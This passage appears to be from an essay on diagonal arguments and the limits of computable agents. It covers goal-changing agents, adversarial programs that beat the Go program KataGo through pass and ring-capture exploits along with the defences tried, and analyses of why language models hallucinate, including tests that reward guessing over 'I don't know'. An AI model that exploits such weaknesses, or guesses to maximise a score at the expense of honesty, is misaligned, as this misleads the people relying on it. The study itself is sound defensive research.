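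One could object that the distinction is arbitrary, since an agent must deal with whatever problems it meets. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds no independent criterion of fairness by which Yudkowsky and Soares's theory always does best. He argues that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He adds that if someone set out to punish all agents that use a certain theory, an engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

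The blog post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses a symmetry argument to defend excluding unfair problems when comparing decision theories. For every problem that pays $1,000,000 only to agents that use one theory, another pays it only to agents that use a rival theory. If both problems have the same weight, they cancel out, and only the fair problems affect the comparison. The post connects this to the no-free-lunch theorems, which also require some weighting of problems before one method can beat another.

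The equal weights are an assumption about the world and could easily be wrong. People who attack software have more reason to study a program with a million users than one with ten, so a popular agent may meet more problems designed against it than an obscure one. Leaving out unfair problems makes sense when we compare ways of making decisions, but a forecast of how much a particular agent will achieve has to include them in proportion to how often the agent will meet them.

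### Agents that change their goals

An agent that revises its goals by a computable rule is still a program, so the environment in the bit game can run it too. Whether it loses depends on which goal we use to keep score. Take an agent that wants to match the environment's bit in odd rounds and to differ from it in even rounds. These are its average scores in two environments that run its program:

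| Environment | Scored by matching in every round | Scored by the agent's current goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays the opposite bit | 0 | 1/2 |
| Works out the current goal and plays the bit that frustrates it | 1/2 | 0 |

An environment can reduce either score to 0, but not both, because in even rounds the agent always succeeds by one standard or the other.

No environment can defeat an agent that may choose its goal after each round, because the agent can adopt whatever just happened as its goal, like a thermostat that resets its target to the current temperature. But to compare such an agent with others, we need a standard that it can't revise. If the standard is matching bits, the agent still scores 0 in the first environment.

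Choosing new goals at random doesn't give goal-changing agents an advantage either. If an agent chooses its goal by a hidden coin toss, the environment can't predict which bit will frustrate that goal. But a fixed-goal agent can use the same coin to choose its bit, and it also averages 1/2. Likewise, if an agent's new goals come from a source that no program can imitate, a fixed-goal agent could use that source to choose its actions.

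### Changing frames

Another claim is that human minds escape these limits by changing frames, while a program can only compute within a fixed set of symbols and rules. On this view, a program that knew only Newton's physics could never give up absolute time for relative time, as Einstein did. Similarly, a program trying to rescue a failing media company would miss the chance to make money from the company's property.

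A fixed set of symbols is not much of a restriction. Einstein explained relativity in ordinary letters and mathematical notation, all of which we can code as 0s and 1s. Fixed rules don't restrict an agent much either, because a universal machine follows one set of rules and can still run programs with any others. Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable way of predicting data, so with enough evidence it would shift its weight from Newton's predictions to Einstein's. Its goal of predicting accurately would stay the same, just as the entrepreneur who sells the buildings still has the goal of making money.

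Supporters of the claim also offer a proof from Rice's theorem, but its conclusion doesn't follow. They argue that because no program can determine, for every policy, whether that policy is nearly optimal on all problems, no computable policy is nearly optimal on all problems. Rice's theorem limits a program's ability to judge every other program, which doesn't rule out writing a particular policy that is nearly optimal.

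If people change frames by a computable process, a program could do the same, and the diagonal constructions would apply to both. If the process is uncomputable, constructions that have to run a copy of the agent could fail for people. But examples of brilliant ideas can't show that the process is uncomputable, since a program can print any finite text, including Einstein's papers.

Some changes of frame do alter what counts as success. An investor who loses money may decide that the experience was worth more than the money. That may be wise, but it raises the same difficulty about scoring, because the investor has succeeded by the new standard and failed by the old one.

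### Results that need a fixed goal

A few of the earlier results do depend on the goal staying fixed. An agent needs a safety proof for its successors only if it wants them to meet its own standard. If it didn't care what they did, it could build any of them immediately, and Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle. They might then do great harm by the agent's original standard.

Whether a situation is a trap also depends on the agent's goal staying the same. A place where the reward is 0 forever is a trap for an agent that wants reward, but it stops being one if the agent comes to want something it can find there. Changing goals could also free AIXI from a dogmatic prior that makes it expect punishment for disobeying. If it became curious enough to disobey once, it might discover that the punishment doesn't exist. But a fixed goal that included curiosity from the start would have the same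 effect, and either agent would lose everything if the punishment were real.

The diagonal goal is the clearest case where an agent benefits from being able to change its goals. An agent that keeps trying to bring about a state that it never brings about will fail forever. An agent that can drop this goal won't achieve it either, but may move on to a goal it can achieve.

Changing goals also has a drawback, because an agent's earlier and later selves may work against each other. This can happen even when the goal stays the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step to their example, in which the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows causal decision theory knows that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. This buyer wants money on both days. If he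 expected to want something else on Tuesday, he might have reason to pay far more to restrain himself.

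## Failures found in real systems

The predictors and sellers in these problems are imaginary, but some real AI systems have failed in ways that resemble the proofs. Researchers trained opponents against a copy of a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, and the opponents won nearly every game. Language models sometimes give false answers very confidently, and several papers use a diagonal argument to prove that some such answers are unavoidable.

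### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. One of the strongest programs is KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines the positions that could follow. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

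Researchers trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo, which they froze so that it couldn't learn from the attack. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. The attacker began with random play and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

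Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The training took about 14 per cent of KataGo's computing power. The attack also works on KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
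| 10,000,000 | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each, but they show that more search helps KataGo without solving the problem. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

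### Comparison with a diagonal construction

Like the environment in the bit game, the attacker is built using access to the agent it defeats, and it does badly against other agents. When Wang and colleagues tested it against two other superhuman programs, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The contest is also a fair problem, because the result depends only on the moves KataGo makes.

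A diagonal construction, however, has to run the agent in full to find out exactly what it will do. Wang and colleagues tried an attacker that did this, simulating KataGo's whole search each time it predicted a reply. This multiplied the attacker's computation by the number of positions KataGo searches. Their main attacker avoided most of that computation by using KataGo's network without the search, which predicts KataGo's moves less accurately but was good enough to win.

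It can do so because KataGo misjudges a whole type of position. The attacker only has to steer the game towards one such position and doesn't need an exact sequence of moves. For the same reason, adding hidden coin tosses to KataGo's choice of moves would probably help much less than it helps the agent in the bit game. Pelrine won even though he couldn't predict the bot's every move.

Go also differs from the bit game in having a perfect strategy. If the rules forbid repeated positions and prevent ties by adding half a point to one side's score, every game ends with a winner, and one colour has a strategy that beats every opponent, even one with a copy of the strategy. The strategy needs no randomness because the players take turns and see the whole board. Nobody can compute it for a full-sized board, so KataGo must have some weaknesses, but no theorem implies that amateurs must be able to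 see one.

Wu explains the weakness in a comment on the blog post *Beyond the Board*. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings of stones are rare in those games. They also come in a huge number of varieties, depending on their size, the empty points inside them and the groups around them. So KataGo has too little experience to judge them well, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over. Wu expects any one attacker to find one or two of the many flaws and then stop looking, because it is already winning.

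### Defending KataGo

After Wang and colleagues published their attack, Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games to start from positions with rings. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo had won all 50 games against the original attacker while searching only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that version, the attacker won 47 per cent of games, still by capturing rings, even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

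Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was Wu's, by then with much more training. Another was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the type of network KataGo used, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, the type used in language models. They trained attackers against each:

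| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the first and third rows needed about 5 or 6 per cent as much computing power as the programs they beat. The first-row attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repetition then stops KataGo from recapturing. According to Wu, this rule almost never affects the result of a game, and the network hasn't learned that it matters here. This attack doesn't use rings, but the same version of KataGo also loses to attacks that do. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that another attacker beat that version in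 65 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move and in 27 per cent at 65,536.

The arms race looks like Lucas's game, in which the mechanist adds a Gödel sentence to the machine and Lucas finds the next one. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, and further training then usually produced an attacker that could beat it. But Lucas has a method that works on every consistent machine, while an attacker has to search for a new weakness each time and may not find one. The attacker in the third row won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and more training didn't help. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough attacks, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing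 power.

Later work has reduced the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut an attacking program's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. KataGo now has transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, from the analysis service AI Sensei, describes them as significantly stronger. But strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of safety from attack, as the original KataGo showed. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu estimates that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. He still considers the problem unsolved, because there are too many unusual cases to cover with examples.

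### A proof that language models must err

When a language model produces a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define the term more broadly. They assume that every question has one correct answer, given by a computable function f, and count any other answer as a hallucination.

Their proof is easiest to follow for a single model, with all possible questions listed as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Here h₀ is the model before training, and hᵢ is the model after it has learned the correct answers to the first i questions. The proof defines the correct answer to sᵢ, written f(sᵢ), as any answer other than the one hᵢ gives. This isn't circular, because hᵢ depends only on the answers to earlier questions. A program can carry out each step, so f is computable. However long the training lasts, the model gets the next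 question wrong, just as any computable predictor fails on the sequence Putnam constructs for it.

The errors become far more numerous if the correct answer to sᵢ must differ from the answers of all the versions h₀, h₁ and so on up to hᵢ. Each version hⱼ of the model is then wrong about every question from sⱼ on. The same method produces errors in every model on a list, provided that a program can generate the list. One such list covers all models whose running time stays below some fixed power of the length of the question, which Xu and colleagues take to include every existing language model.

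The argument fails without the condition on the list. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument but claims that a program can list all computable language models. No program can do this, and Turing warned about this confusion in 1936.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models. They exclude models that always reply "I don't know", which never hallucinate, and models that get information about the correct answers from elsewhere, such as a database or a search engine. Their conclusion also depends on defining the correct answers with a function built to contradict the model, whereas ordinary facts, such as the capital of France, don't change in response to a model's answer. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for errors on problems a model can compute, which include nearly all the factual questions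 people ask.

Some of the other examples do not involve contradicting the model. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model with limited time must fail when n is large. But for n = 100, every person and computer would fail too.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the proof to models that choose their answers at random. The proof gives each model a question on which every answer counts as correct except the model's most likely one. On a yes-or-no question, the model is then wrong at least half the time, as in the bit game. But a model that chooses evenly among 1,000 possible answers is wrong only once in 1,000 tries. Real questions usually have few correct answers and many wrong ones, so choosing at random would make a model less accurate.

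### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues accept the diagonal proof but deny that it explains any practical problem. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make a mistake, if people almost never ask those questions. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly will make a mistake less than once in a million questions.

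Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can make the probability of error as small as we like for any set of correct answers, including answers that no program can compute. Their method stores every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question recurs, and otherwise returns nothing, which they count as an error. If users' questions come from the same source as the training questions, then with enough data, the method will have stored nearly every question users ask.

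The method needs an enormous amount of data, all of it correct. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings of letters and spaces, and in the worst case people might ask any of them. Unless we know something about how long the questions are likely to be, we can't work out in advance how much data would be enough. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language, and they don't recommend using theirs.

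They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble, we should blame the data or the algorithm rather than diagonalization. They are right about diagonalization, but the data may still be impossible to fix. If the necessary training set is too large to collect, some errors are unavoidable in practice, for a reason closer to the no-free-lunch theorems than to diagonalization.

### Why language models guess

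Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more useful explanation of the errors people see in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A computer can answer this question, since a program with the date stored in one line of text would get it right.

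Kalai and colleagues trace language models' false statements first to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every statement, so we can use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. The proof assumes that there are many more possible false statements than true ones, and that the model's probabilities are roughly accurate on average, which pretraining encourages.

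A model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

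Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because of how developers grade models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give less credit for it than for an answer containing errors. Guessing a birthday gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and answering "I don't know" gives it none, so a model that aims for a high score should always guess.

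They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. For example, a test could give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −9 for a wrong answer. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then lose one point on average by answering, and answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. The model's goal of a high score stays fixed, but how often it should guess depends on the scoring.

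Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else, although it would then answer fewer questions. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' exceptions, and with Panigrahy and Sharan's result that an accurate system can decline to answer a diagonal question.

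Better methods can also remove an error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A diagonal argument applies equally to both models, so it can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

### When someone looks for the failures

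Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee holds only if users' questions come from the same source as the training data. KataGo shows how much an opponent who chooses the cases can change the results. When KataGo played itself, it met a ring of stones so rarely that misjudging one barely affected its results. The attacker set up games so that the same mistake decided nearly all of them. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection against someone who benefits from finding the rare errors.

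Finding such weaknesses can still take a long time. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness until they trained a program to look for one. Their attack program needed a copy of KataGo it could query without limit. Keeping a system's program secret makes this harder, but Pelrine's wins show that an attack learned on a public copy can work against a bot whose network the attacker can't query. Wang and colleagues warn that people could use open systems to find attacks on closed ones.

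All of these attacks also targeted programs that didn't change. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could keep updating while attackers are trying to exploit it. This should help most when corrections take little effort and attacks take a lot, as in the arms race. Updating doesn't defeat the environment in the bit game, which can copy the agent's learning rule as well as its current program. But a real attacker would have to repeat part of its search after each update. Correcting a language model's mistake about a birthday is easier, because the birthday won't change in response to the correction.
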